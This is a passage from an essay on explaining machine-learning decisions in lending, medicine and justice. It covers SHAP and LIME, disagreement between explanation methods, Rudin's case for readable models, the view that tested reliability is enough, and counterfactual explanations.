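| | Missed payment | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 20 | 50 |
| **High income** | 40 | 90 |

Suppose also that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average output is 50. An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets 20, and SHAP divides the 30-point difference among the input features.

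SHAP does so by revealing her details one at a time. Revealing her low income first lowers the expected output from 50 to 35, the average of 20 and 50. Revealing the missed payment then lowers it to 20, so each feature accounts for 15 points. In the other order, the missed payment lowers the output from 50 to 30, and the low income lowers it from 30 to 20. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 12.5 points to income and 17.5 to the missed payment, making the missed payment the main reason.

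Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of sharing meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the gap between the average and the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. Thirty features have over a billion combinations, so in practice programs estimate the shares from samples.

### When explanations conflict

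Now suppose the lender compares the same applicant only with people who have high incomes, half of whom have a clean record. The average output in that group is 65, which is 45 points above hers, and SHAP divides those 45 points between her income and the missed payment. If her income is revealed first, the output falls to 35, and the missed payment then lowers it to 20. In the other order, the missed payment lowers it to 40 and her income lowers it to 20. Averaged over the two orders, income accounts for 25 points and the missed payment for 20, so her income is now the main reason. Neither the network nor the applicant has changed, and both calculations are correct. Each explains why she scored lower than a different group, but an applicant who receives only one is unlikely to know that.

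Chance can have a similar effect. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of the uncertainty in LIME's explanations to the random choice of altered copies. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for SHAP, where two runs on the same loan application can produce different lists of important features.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanation methods disagree. In one experiment, they trained a neural network to predict from seven facts about a defendant whether COMPAS would rate that person as high-risk. They then explained its outputs with six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and compared how each pair of methods ranked the seven facts by importance. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the rankings tended to run in opposite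 directions for at least several defendants. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP produced very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting explanations of the same decision. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey on how people choose between conflicting explanations, most respondents either relied on something arbitrary, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

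Some of this conflict is harmless, because the methods measure different things. One of the six estimates how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, while another multiplies that estimate by the feature's current value. The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, a simple weighted formula much like the lender's old one. The conflict still supports Rudin's case, because people can check explanations of logistic regression against the formula itself, but a network has nothing comparable for them to read.

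### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts. Accuracy matters here because applicants might prefer the black box if readable models made many more mistakes. She argues that where data are limited, many different models often predict about equally well, and the larger this set of good models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) develops the argument and recommends readable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, for example where outcomes are noisy and such models have already done well on similar problems.

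Being able to read a model can help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed the results by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came when the team could see what a model was doing and so found errors in the records and false assumptions about them.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the trade-off between accuracy and readability on two public problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to inspect. In both cases the best black box was right 89% of the time and the best readable model 88%.

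The school could tutor only a quarter of its pupils and the assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also measured how many of the top-scoring quarter the models had got right. Both types of model scored 77% for pupils, but for houses the best black box scored 85% and the best readable model 78%. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this difference, even though accuracy in the top quarter is closer to what the assessors need.

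They also tested whether people understood the readable models better. In each field, 168 people who worked in it saw one readable model and one black box. They tried to predict what each model would do with a particular pupil or house, and to name its most important feature. Overall, participants did not do significantly better with the readable models, and they found them more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the feature at the top as the most important, though the instructions told them otherwise. This is a problem for Rudin, but a smaller one than it seems, because participants had a ranking of the important features for every model, including the black boxes, and most spent around ten minutes on the whole survey. The survey also did not test a use that readable models allow, which is for a person with a reason to check a decision, such as a refused applicant's lawyer, to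 go through the model line by line.

Later comparisons on tables of data had similarly mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases. The better of two standard readable models came within about four points of the best black box on five datasets, but fell short by 10 and 19 points on the other two. The paper also presents a new type of neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable. This network came within about two points of the best black box on six of the seven datasets. In a study of nearly 100 datasets, summarised in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, a more readable model was no less accurate on almost 70% of them and less accurate on the rest.

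Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which evaluates sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, finds that those designed to produce the shortest models take much longer to train. Rudin accepts the extra work because an analyst's time matters less than avoiding a flawed system for deciding who goes to prison. She is more worried that companies have little reason to build readable models, because nobody can charge a licence fee for three short rules.

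She therefore suggests a law that would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The evidence is a good argument for at least the weaker rule, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much that a lender can't know it without trying one. Neither rule would settle the housing case, where the assessors would still have to decide whether seven points of precision are worth more than a model they can read.

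### Images, speech and language

A short list of rules about the millions of pixels in a photograph would be useless, because a single pixel means little by itself, unlike each of the few facts in a loan application. Sound recordings have the same problem. Rudin agrees that deep networks brought major gains with these kinds of data, and proposes building readable parts into them.

One such network identifies birds. During training it collects typical details, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and it labels a new photograph by comparing parts of it with these details and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. Their explanations improve on a heat map because the comparisons they show are the ones that produce the label. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and the layers that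 judge similarity are as hard to follow as those in an ordinary network, so a birdwatcher can understand only the last step of the reasoning.

No set of rules that a person could read can summarise a medical record or answer questions about it as well as a large language model, and researchers who study how such models work are far from a full account of one. For these tasks, requiring a readable model means doing without AI or accepting a much worse system. The chest X-ray program is an intermediate case. Ursin and colleagues describe a readable alternative that finds similar stored images, but it is less accurate than a deep network, so a hospital that insisted on it would make more wrong diagnoses. Rudin's proposed law would not require the hospital to use it, because the law applies only where performance is equal. Her objections to after-the-fact explanations would still apply to the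 system the hospital used instead.

### When an approximation is good enough

People who think explanation comes in degrees can agree that every imitation of a model is wrong somewhere and still find some imitations useful. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded from the start that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They asked only that it match the model's behavior near the case being explained. Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to use the explanation for.

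An engineer looking for faults may need only a clue. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME's output suggested that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were about atheism. An engineer can check this clue by deleting the word and running the program again, so it matters little if LIME is sometimes wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Even Rudin thinks an after-the-fact explanation would have been enough to reveal that a network for reading X-rays was relying on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine.

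An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time needs a more exact explanation, and a counterfactual explanation can provide it. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, it can check this by running the altered application through the network. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply here, because a counterfactual explanation doesn't imitate the network. Rudin objects instead that several counterfactuals may be true at once. One applicant may find it easier to pay off debts and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant.

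Contesting the decision is the hardest purpose to serve, because the applicant needs the actual grounds for it. The lender would have to run several tests to show that an approximation is good enough for this. It can run both the network and the imitation on her application and withhold the explanation if the results differ. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful an explanation is and telling the user, which partly answers the complaint that nobody knows where the errors are. But the COMPAS example shows that two models can give the same results for different reasons, so the lender should also change the feature cited in the explanation and check that the network's output moves as predicted. It should repeat the explanation with other settings and another random sample. It should also report the results separately for small groups and for applicants close to the cut-off, because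 the average can be good despite failures there.

An engineer has good reason to run these tests properly, but a lender facing a complaint may not. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got her loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. The bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Its explanation is true and would pass every test above. She could have checked for herself whether a readable model used sex, but with a black box she depends on someone with access to the network and no stake in the answer, such as a regulator, to test whether her sex affected the decision.

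## The view that tested reliability is enough

A regulator doesn't need to follow the reasoning of the lender's network to find out whether it treats women worse than men. The regulator can submit the same application twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, and compare the results. Some philosophers think such tests can serve most of the purposes people want explanations for. They judge a system by how often it is right, for whom and under what conditions, and they would accept one that does well enough even if nobody can explain it.

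### Medicines nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019, and *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman 2023) discusses it critically. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped, and London thinks that was enough.

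London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer knows the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand, so we can reasonably ask for the calculation. Knowledge of disease is much less complete, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them, and they developed the disease more often than those who took none.

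Insisting on explanations can therefore lead to deaths. Suppose 100 people have a disease. A black box that detects 95% of cases misses five, and a readable model that detects 90% misses ten, so a hospital that chooses the readable model leaves five more people undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that patients gain enough in return. In this example, doctors would have to use what they read in the model to find at least five of the ten people it missed.

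Accuracy also depends on how many healthy people a tool wrongly flags. Suppose the 100 patients are among 10,000 people the hospital tests, and the black box wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy people while the readable model flags 5%. The hospital would then send 990 healthy people for further tests if it used the black box, and 495 if it used the readable model. Which tool is better depends on how dangerous the disease is and how unpleasant the further tests are. Someone has to weigh these harms before calling either tool more accurate, but they can do so without looking inside either model.

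London also thinks that people often blame opacity for problems caused by using a model to answer the wrong question. One neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave those with asthma a lower than average risk. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. It would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who could do without that care. London would treat AI systems like drugs. Regulators would approve each one for a specific use after trials comparing it with usual care, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

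Buijsman objects that doctors make decisions about drugs, whereas a diagnostic program takes part in making decisions. A doctor who couldn't say how lithium works could still say that she prescribed it because it had helped patients with similar symptoms. The objection weakens the analogy with drugs more than the conclusion that tested reliability is enough, since a doctor who follows a well-tested program can give the same sort of reason. But the doctor prescribing lithium knows which symptoms to compare, while a doctor using a black-box program may not know which similarities between patients matter.

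### What counts as reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the view on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. In their example, medical staff are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if the program that calculated it reliably gets doses right. A run of correct answers is not enough to justify the belief, because an unreliable program can be lucky for a while.

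Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. One is verification and validation, which means comparing a system's results with known solutions and experimental data. Another is robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a crude simplification in it. The others are the history of successes and failures with such systems and expert judgement. Durán (2025) extends the approach to machine learning more widely and looks for indicators in how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm.

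Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods can replace this work. If a second program explains the dose calculator, a doctor has to trust the second program too, and an attractive heat map is no evidence that it describes the first one correctly. Buijsman replies that people can check some explanations directly, as when a lender reruns an altered application to confirm a counterfactual. Durán and Jongsma still accept transparency as a further indicator of reliability, and at one point call it necessary, but they don't say how it combines with the other indicators.

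Durán and Jongsma also argue that a program's reliability doesn't settle how doctors should act on its results. A program may reliably detect that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the program and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the options with patients and remain responsible for the choice, as doctors already are when they use MRI scanners they don't fully understand.

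A harder problem is that reliability is always measured over some group of cases. Suppose a program is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. It could be right about 873 of the 900 patients under 70, which is 97%, but only 77 of the 100 who are 70 or older. An 80-year-old who hears that the program is 95% reliable has been misled. Testers can report results by age, but only if they think to, and a program's failures may depend on a feature that nobody recorded.

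### Right answers for the wrong reason

Wojciech Samek, who develops explanation methods in Berlin, sets out the comparison with medicines in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Künstliche Intelligenz* and then rejects it. He writes that researchers judged models only by their scores for years, and that explanation methods then showed that some models with good scores relied on shortcuts.

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen, Samek and colleagues, 2019), which examined two models that labelled photographs from a standard collection of 9,963 images. Both did very well on the usual test, including on pictures of horses. Heat maps for one model, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider. Heat maps for the other, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner of certain pictures,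 which contained a small copyright mark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this mark, which was distinctive of horse pictures. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of a contest based on these images had all overlooked the marks for many years.

To confirm the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the mark out of horse pictures, and the older model no longer recognised the horses. Then they pasted a mark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how the horse had learned to read its questioners' faces.

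Defenders of testing can reply that the model passed a bad test. Its makers tested it on pictures held back from the same collection, which had the same marks. Photographs from elsewhere would have exposed its reliance on the mark. London asks for tests on several datasets that reflect the variety of real conditions, followed by a trial in use. The proof of this reliance also came from a test, since cutting and pasting requires no access to the model's insides.

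A good test could show what this reply claims, but testers have to know what to vary. Nobody had thought of pasting copyright marks onto pictures of cars until a heat map highlighted the corner of a picture. A trial in new conditions can reveal that a model fails even if nobody has guessed why, but only if it happens to include the conditions that matter. A hospital program that relies on some quirk of the local X-ray machine would pass a trial in that hospital but might fail after the hospital replaced the machine.

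Explanations can also miss such shortcuts. The deep network had looked sound on horses, but it recognised some aeroplanes by the strips that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. People who looked through the heat maps had not noticed this, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they used a program to sort large numbers of heat maps into groups. In both cases an explanation suggested where to look and a test settled the question, so explanations and tests work better together than alone. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works on new cases. If so, testing alone is safest where future cases will closely resemble the tested ones.

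### Finding bias from outcomes

People often want explanations to help them detect discrimination. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that this mistakes one possible means for the end. According to Buijsman, Krishnan thinks people can identify and correct discrimination largely by examining a system's results and training data.

Suppose the lender's network assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar finances, and approves 700 of the men and 600 of the women. Anyone can see this gap without knowing the network's weights. The training data may then show the cause, such as loan officers having refused women more often in the past. Comparing outcomes can also reveal a gap that the regulator's test with swapped applications would miss. If the network has learned to infer an applicant's sex from her job and shopping habits, changing the entry for sex on the form may not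 change the decision, but the gap of 100 loans remains. Researchers found the racial gap in COMPAS's errors by comparing its scores with what happened later.

Buijsman accepts much of this but adds that such checks are not guaranteed to find every problem. They work only for groups that someone has thought to compare and has data on. They also leave individual cases unresolved. The gap does not show which of the 400 women the lender refused would have received a loan if they had been men. That hardly matters to a regulator who wants the lender to fix its system, but a woman who wants her own refusal overturned needs to know whether she is one of them.

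Krishnan applies the same reasoning to disagreements between a person and a system. If the two agree while relying on different evidence, their agreement is a reason for more confidence in the conclusion, and testers can find out which features a system responds to without tracing its calculations. Buijsman answers that when a person and a system reach different conclusions from the same evidence, a list of features won't show which of them handled the evidence better. Buijsman also suspects that explanations help people spot individual errors, though this is partly an empirical question.

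### Explanations that promise too much

Testing looks more attractive if the available explanations are poor. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that after-the-fact explanations don't serve the purposes lawmakers want them for. A Canadian bill of 2022 would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen say that the usual methods often cannot supply these, since they build an account of the decision afterwards, and call such explanations "insincere-by-design". Several explanations can also fit the same decision, so an applicant can't rely on the one she gets when she plans what to do next. She also can't tell from it whether she has grounds for resentment, since that usually depends on why someone acted as they did.

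Rudin concludes that serious decisions need readable models. Babic and Cohen see the appeal but stress that this requirement would reduce accuracy in some fields, because the most accurate systems there cannot be readable. They would rather have society choose openly between accuracy and readability than pretend that after-the-fact explanations provide both.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) goes further and concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. It distinguishes the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that support it. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because he dislikes her accent, and she couldn't have afforded the loan anyway. There was a good reason to refuse her, but it wasn't his reason. A justification needs only reasons that support the decision, and people can find those without knowing what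 went on inside a black box. But most people would think the officer wronged the applicant even though his decision was correct, and this account of justification leaves that wrong out.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, is more hopeful about after-the-fact explanations. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on researchers who can take responsibility for their results, and that nobody can take responsibility for the workings of an opaque system. Peters replies that human minds are opaque too. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to deposits in a brain scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't be sure that nothing else influenced her. Peters argues that if this kind of uncertainty were a reason to distrust an AI system, we would have to distrust every scientist as well.

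But Peters denies that reliability alone is enough, and argues that developers of AI for science should also have experts check their models, involve scientists in the design, keep monitoring performance and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to the model. Peters thinks trust comes in degrees, so researchers can trust an opaque system somewhat less than a human colleague and still use its results. The comparison with human minds also has a limit that matters outside science, because a flawed program can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a radiologist's mistake usually affects one patient at a time.

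### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the need for an explanation depends on the harm a particular decision can do, and that participants in the debate are wrong to demand explanations of AI as such. By analogy, Robbins's daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother but not if she suddenly starts to dance, and it would be odd to demand that children be explicable in general.

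On this view, many uses of AI need no explanation. When a bank's program flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm that she made it. Another program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that the program can do no harm, because an operator can still recognise a cardiac arrest that it misses, but concedes in a footnote that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest when the program gives no alert.

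Some decisions, such as refusing a loan, do require an explanation, and Robbins argues that nobody should use machine learning for them. An explanation is useful only to someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. If the explanation is that the applicant is short and lives in a mainly black neighbourhood, a loan officer must know that neither fact should count. But a lender that already knows which considerations should decide the matter can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

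Buijsman finds the flaw in the argument's last step. People can judge, for good reasons, whether someone drives well without being able to write down rules for driving. Researchers turned to machine learning because such rules are so hard to write. Rules for lending look easier, but a lender may know that income and missed payments should count and that height should not, and still not know whether a missed payment should lower a score by one point or three. The lender can learn that from past loans. The argument also overlooks readable models that a program has learned from data, such as the three-rule list for predicting arrests. Nobody had to know those rules beforehand, and anyone can inspect them. The argument therefore works better against black boxes in lending than against machine learning.

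### Outputs people can check

Robbins returned to the subject in December 2025 with *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025), which distinguishes outputs that people can check independently from those they can't. The paper's example of a checkable output is a program's classification of a mole as cancerous. A doctor will order a biopsy, and its result matters far more than the program's reasons. An explanation might still suggest something new about skin cancer for researchers to investigate, but Robbins sees no ethical need for one.

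Computer-checked proofs in mathematics are an even clearer case. Every step is written in a formal language, and a program confirms that it follows from what came before. AI systems can now write such proofs, and although nobody can trace how they arrived at each line, this casts no doubt on the result. People must still check that the formal statement of the theorem matches what mathematicians mean by it, but they can do that by reading the statement themselves.

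Even so, a checked proof can leave mathematicians dissatisfied. Many of them value solving a problem mainly for the mathematical understanding it brings, and a proof can be correct in every line without showing a reader why the theorem is true. A full account of the AI system's weights would not give them that understanding either.

Few outputs are as easy to check as a proof. Even the diagnosis of a mole is harder to check than it seems, because doctors mainly biopsy moles that look dangerous. If the program wrongly calls a mole harmless, there may be no biopsy to reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are found only if a trial follows up the patients the program cleared.

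A program that labels a job applicant a "good candidate" is at the other extreme. Robbins argues that no later event can confirm the label. The person may do well in the job even though a rejected applicant would have done better, and reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good. In such cases, people need to judge the considerations behind the choice. Robbins thinks after-the-fact explanations can't reveal these reliably, and compares using one to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose as it did. Robbins recommends avoiding black boxes where people need to know the grounds for a decision.

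Robbins places loan refusals in this group too. A lender can see which of its borrowers repay, but it can't learn how many of the people its network would reject would have repaid unless it lends to some of them. Its record may look excellent even if most of its refusals are mistakes. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of Babic and Cohen's article, accepts that better performance may be worth a loss of understanding in many medical uses. But Price holds that people need to understand why a decision was made when fair procedure or democratic freedom is at stake.

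## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

A system can be accurate on average and still give someone grounds for complaint. In 2020, many British pupils got automatically calculated grades because the pandemic kept them from sitting their final exams. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, notes that the calculation factored in each school's expected performance, which lowered the grades of pupils at weaker schools. A gifted pupil at a weak school would have had a complaint even if the calculation was right about most of her classmates, but she would have needed to know what had counted against her to pursue it.

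Some philosophers think people in her position have a right to that knowledge. Taylor, following the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, holds that a right to explanation exists only if the case for explanations is strong enough to justify the burden on those who must provide them. Showing that an explanation would be useful is not enough, because a lender might have to redesign its software, train its staff and give up some secrecy to provide it.

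### Planning, power and control

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people are owed explanations because they need them to stand up for themselves when they deal with institutions. They need to be able to plan under an institution's rules and to challenge its mistakes. The lender's old formula shows how an explanation helps with both. A woman who knows beforehand that each year at an address earns half a point can apply before she moves house. If she learns after a refusal that the lender counted one missed payment, she may recognise a bill that she paid on time and challenge the error that lost her the loan. Knowing that the lender's system is right about 95% of applicants would not help her plan her application or find the error.

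If people are told the rules in advance, some applicants will use them to game the system. Telling a refused applicant which facts about her the lender used carries less of that risk, so it is easier to argue for explanations that help people challenge mistakes than for explanations that help them plan. Both kinds matter more when people have no real alternative. Someone who can choose among ten lenders with different rules depends less on an explanation from any one of them than a pupil with only one set of exam grades depends on an explanation of those grades.

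In a 2024 essay on legitimacy and democratic duties of explanation, Seth Lazar argues, in Taylor's summary, that automated decision-making intensifies existing power relations, and that the people who authorise power must be able to determine that those who hold it use it legitimately and with proper authority. Good outcomes alone do not meet this requirement. A tax office that always charged the right amount but let nobody see the rules would still have power that citizens could not check.

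On Lazar's account, the audience for an explanation includes people who got their loans, since they belong to the same political community as those who didn't. The account fits a tax office better than a small lender, which has no public authority and whose customers can often go elsewhere. It fits a large credit agency fairly well, because a person's bank, landlord and phone company can all use the agency's score.

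In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), Bram Vaassen argues that people need to know what causes the things that happen to them in order to shape their own lives, and that an opaque system that makes life-changing decisions can deprive them of that knowledge. If twenty employers reject a woman without explanation, she doesn't know whether to retrain, move to another city or rewrite her CV. She has this problem even if every rejection was correct and nobody abused any power over her.

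Sometimes the reason for a decision is something the person can't change. Taylor gives the example of a health insurer that turns someone down because of an existing illness. The reason is still worth knowing, because the person can look for a different insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

These arguments call for different information. People need the main rules in advance to plan, and the facts and grounds of a particular decision to challenge a mistake in it. Lazar's citizens need to know about the system as a whole, including who authorised it and for what purpose. Vaassen's job applicant needs to know the causes of her rejections, preferably ones she can do something about. None of this requires a full account of a network, but the information has to be true, and an after-the-fact explanation that merely imitates the network may be false.

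### A duty that other duties can outweigh

Cheon, who distinguished the five roles in a loan decision, thinks other writers wrongly assume that explicability has a single purpose and a single audience. In Cheon's view, it should make affected people's trust in a decision warranted and preserve decision-makers' autonomy, meaning their power to decide for themselves whether to follow the system.

The word "warranted" matters because people can trust things that don't deserve it. A bank that won its applicants' confidence with a friendly but empty explanation would not have done its duty. Cheon borrows the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, in which a trustworthy person is competent and also treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act accordingly. Software can be competent, but it cannot respond to reliance in this way, so Cheon applies the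 test to the whole arrangement of software, staff, testers and regulators.

Such an arrangement can make a medicine trustworthy even when how it works is unexplained, but loan applicants expect a fair procedure as well as an accurate result. A regulator's tests can uncover some of what a network responds to, though they rarely settle whether a particular applicant was wronged. Cheon therefore goes too far in arguing that the basis of an opaque system's decision is impossible to discern.

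Cheon's example of a decision-maker is a doctor whose program classifies a mole as skin cancer without giving a reason. If she doesn't know how the program works or when to rely on it, she has little basis for accepting or rejecting the result, although she is responsible to her patient for what she does. A detailed record of the program's errors with different kinds of patients would give her much of what she needs, so this half of Cheon's argument is easier to reconcile with the view that tested reliability is enough.

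Robbins argued that only the decision-maker should get the explanation. A refused applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income doesn't know enough about lending to judge whether that was a good reason. Cheon replies that the applicant may need both the explanation and background knowledge, and that lacking the knowledge is no reason to withhold the explanation. One could add that a debt adviser or lawyer can supply the background knowledge, but only if she can tell them why the lender refused her.

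Besides greater accuracy, Cheon discusses other things that might outweigh the duty to explain:

- **Speed:** an emergency service may have no time to produce explanations.
- **Privacy:** a full explanation of a hiring decision might reveal sensitive information about an applicant.
- **Fairness:** a simple, readable model may rely on facts that closely track race or sex, so Cheon suggests that less explicability could sometimes be fairer.

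Privacy can conflict permanently with the duty to give reasons. The need for speed only justifies delaying an explanation, since an emergency dispatcher who can't wait for one today can still give one to the patient's family next week. The point about fairness is weak, because a network can rely on the same facts and make their use harder to notice.

Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it. A doctor can ask a patient whether she would accept a more accurate diagnosis without an explanation, but lenders rarely ask applicants this, and an applicant who objects usually has to go without the loan. If we accept Cheon's condition, lenders will find it much harder than hospitals to justify an exception.

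### Whether a machine has reasons to give

Taylor accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that automated systems can supply the ones people want. Taylor starts from a common view in the philosophy of science that naming something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. If a window would not have broken without a rock hitting it, the rock helps explain why it broke. But an explanation must also suit the purpose of the person asking.

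Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. Knowing this may be enough if she wants to do better next time. If she wants to know whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. It may be a sign that someone borrows responsibly, or it may count only because it correlates with wealth, in which case using it could entrench inequality. Taylor concludes that people sometimes need to know the reason for a decision, in the sense that a person has reasons for what she does. On this view, programs don't have reasons of this kind.

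Taylor also objects that in complex systems it may be impossible even to find out what made the difference to a decision, and an explanation that exists only in principle is no use to an applicant. A further objection is that companies would have to disclose far more about their decisions than bank managers ever did to provide the reasons people want. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, if a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify intervening, however the system works internally. But Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can protect fairness or a person's autonomy. This is a large concession, because someone who wants to know what to change about her own application learns little from figures about everyone else's.

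The objection is convincing about machines but less so about lenders. The applicant can ask the lender why it uses loan history, because people there chose the records and decided to rely on the result. Taylor answers that organisations usually keep such reasons secret. But a law can require organisations to disclose them, so secrecy does not make the right impossible to fulfil.

The case is harder when the decision rests on a pattern that the network found and nobody chose. The lender's only honest reason may then be that past borrowers like this applicant defaulted more often. That is still a reason, and she can dispute it by asking for the evidence or by arguing that the similarity should not count even if it predicts defaults.

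### What would have changed the answer

The claim that nobody can find out what made the difference is also too pessimistic, at least for many systems. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or do better next time.

The refused applicant, with her 2,500 euros a month, one missed payment and two years at her address, was one point short of the 4 she needed. Several changes would have been enough:

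| Change | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 5 − 0 + 1 | 6 |
| Income of 3,000 euros | 6 − 3 + 1 | 4 |
| Four years at the address | 5 − 3 + 2 | 4 |
| Income of 2,750 euros and three years at the address | 5.5 − 3 + 1.5 | 4 |

Someone who could not see the formula could find the same answers by trial and error. She could submit the application with an income of 2,600 euros, then 2,700, and so on, until the lender approved it at 3,000. This works equally well with a neural network, because it requires only changing the inputs and seeing the result.

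With many features, trial and error would take too long. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore have a program look for the altered application that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (network's output − desired output)² + distance from the original application

The first part penalises versions that miss the desired result, and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ, the weight on the first part, until the output is close enough to the target. To compare euros with years, it divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people.

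That choice affects which explanation the applicant gets. Suppose income typically varies by 500 euros, missed payments by one, and time at an address by four years. Earning 500 euros more is then a distance of 1, and so is having no missed payment. Two more years at the address are a distance of 0.5, so the program would pick that explanation, and the applicant could only wait. If time at an address typically varied by one year, the same two years would be a distance of 2, and the program would pick one of the other two explanations.

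Even a change she can make may not get her the loan. Suppose she hears that an income of 3,000 euros would have been enough, and she moves to another city for a job that pays it. She now has no years at her address, so she scores 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was true, but it assumed that everything else stayed the same. The lender may also have retrained its network by the time she reapplies.

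Counterfactuals have a more serious limit for anyone who wants to contest a decision. They can show that a missed payment made the difference, but not that it should have, so a lender with an unfair rule can still give accurate counterfactuals. It can also choose ones that don't reveal the rule, as the bank did when it told a woman about her income but not about her sex. This would be harder if applicants could choose which facts to change, because the woman could then ask whether a man with the same finances would have got the loan.

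### A refused phone contract

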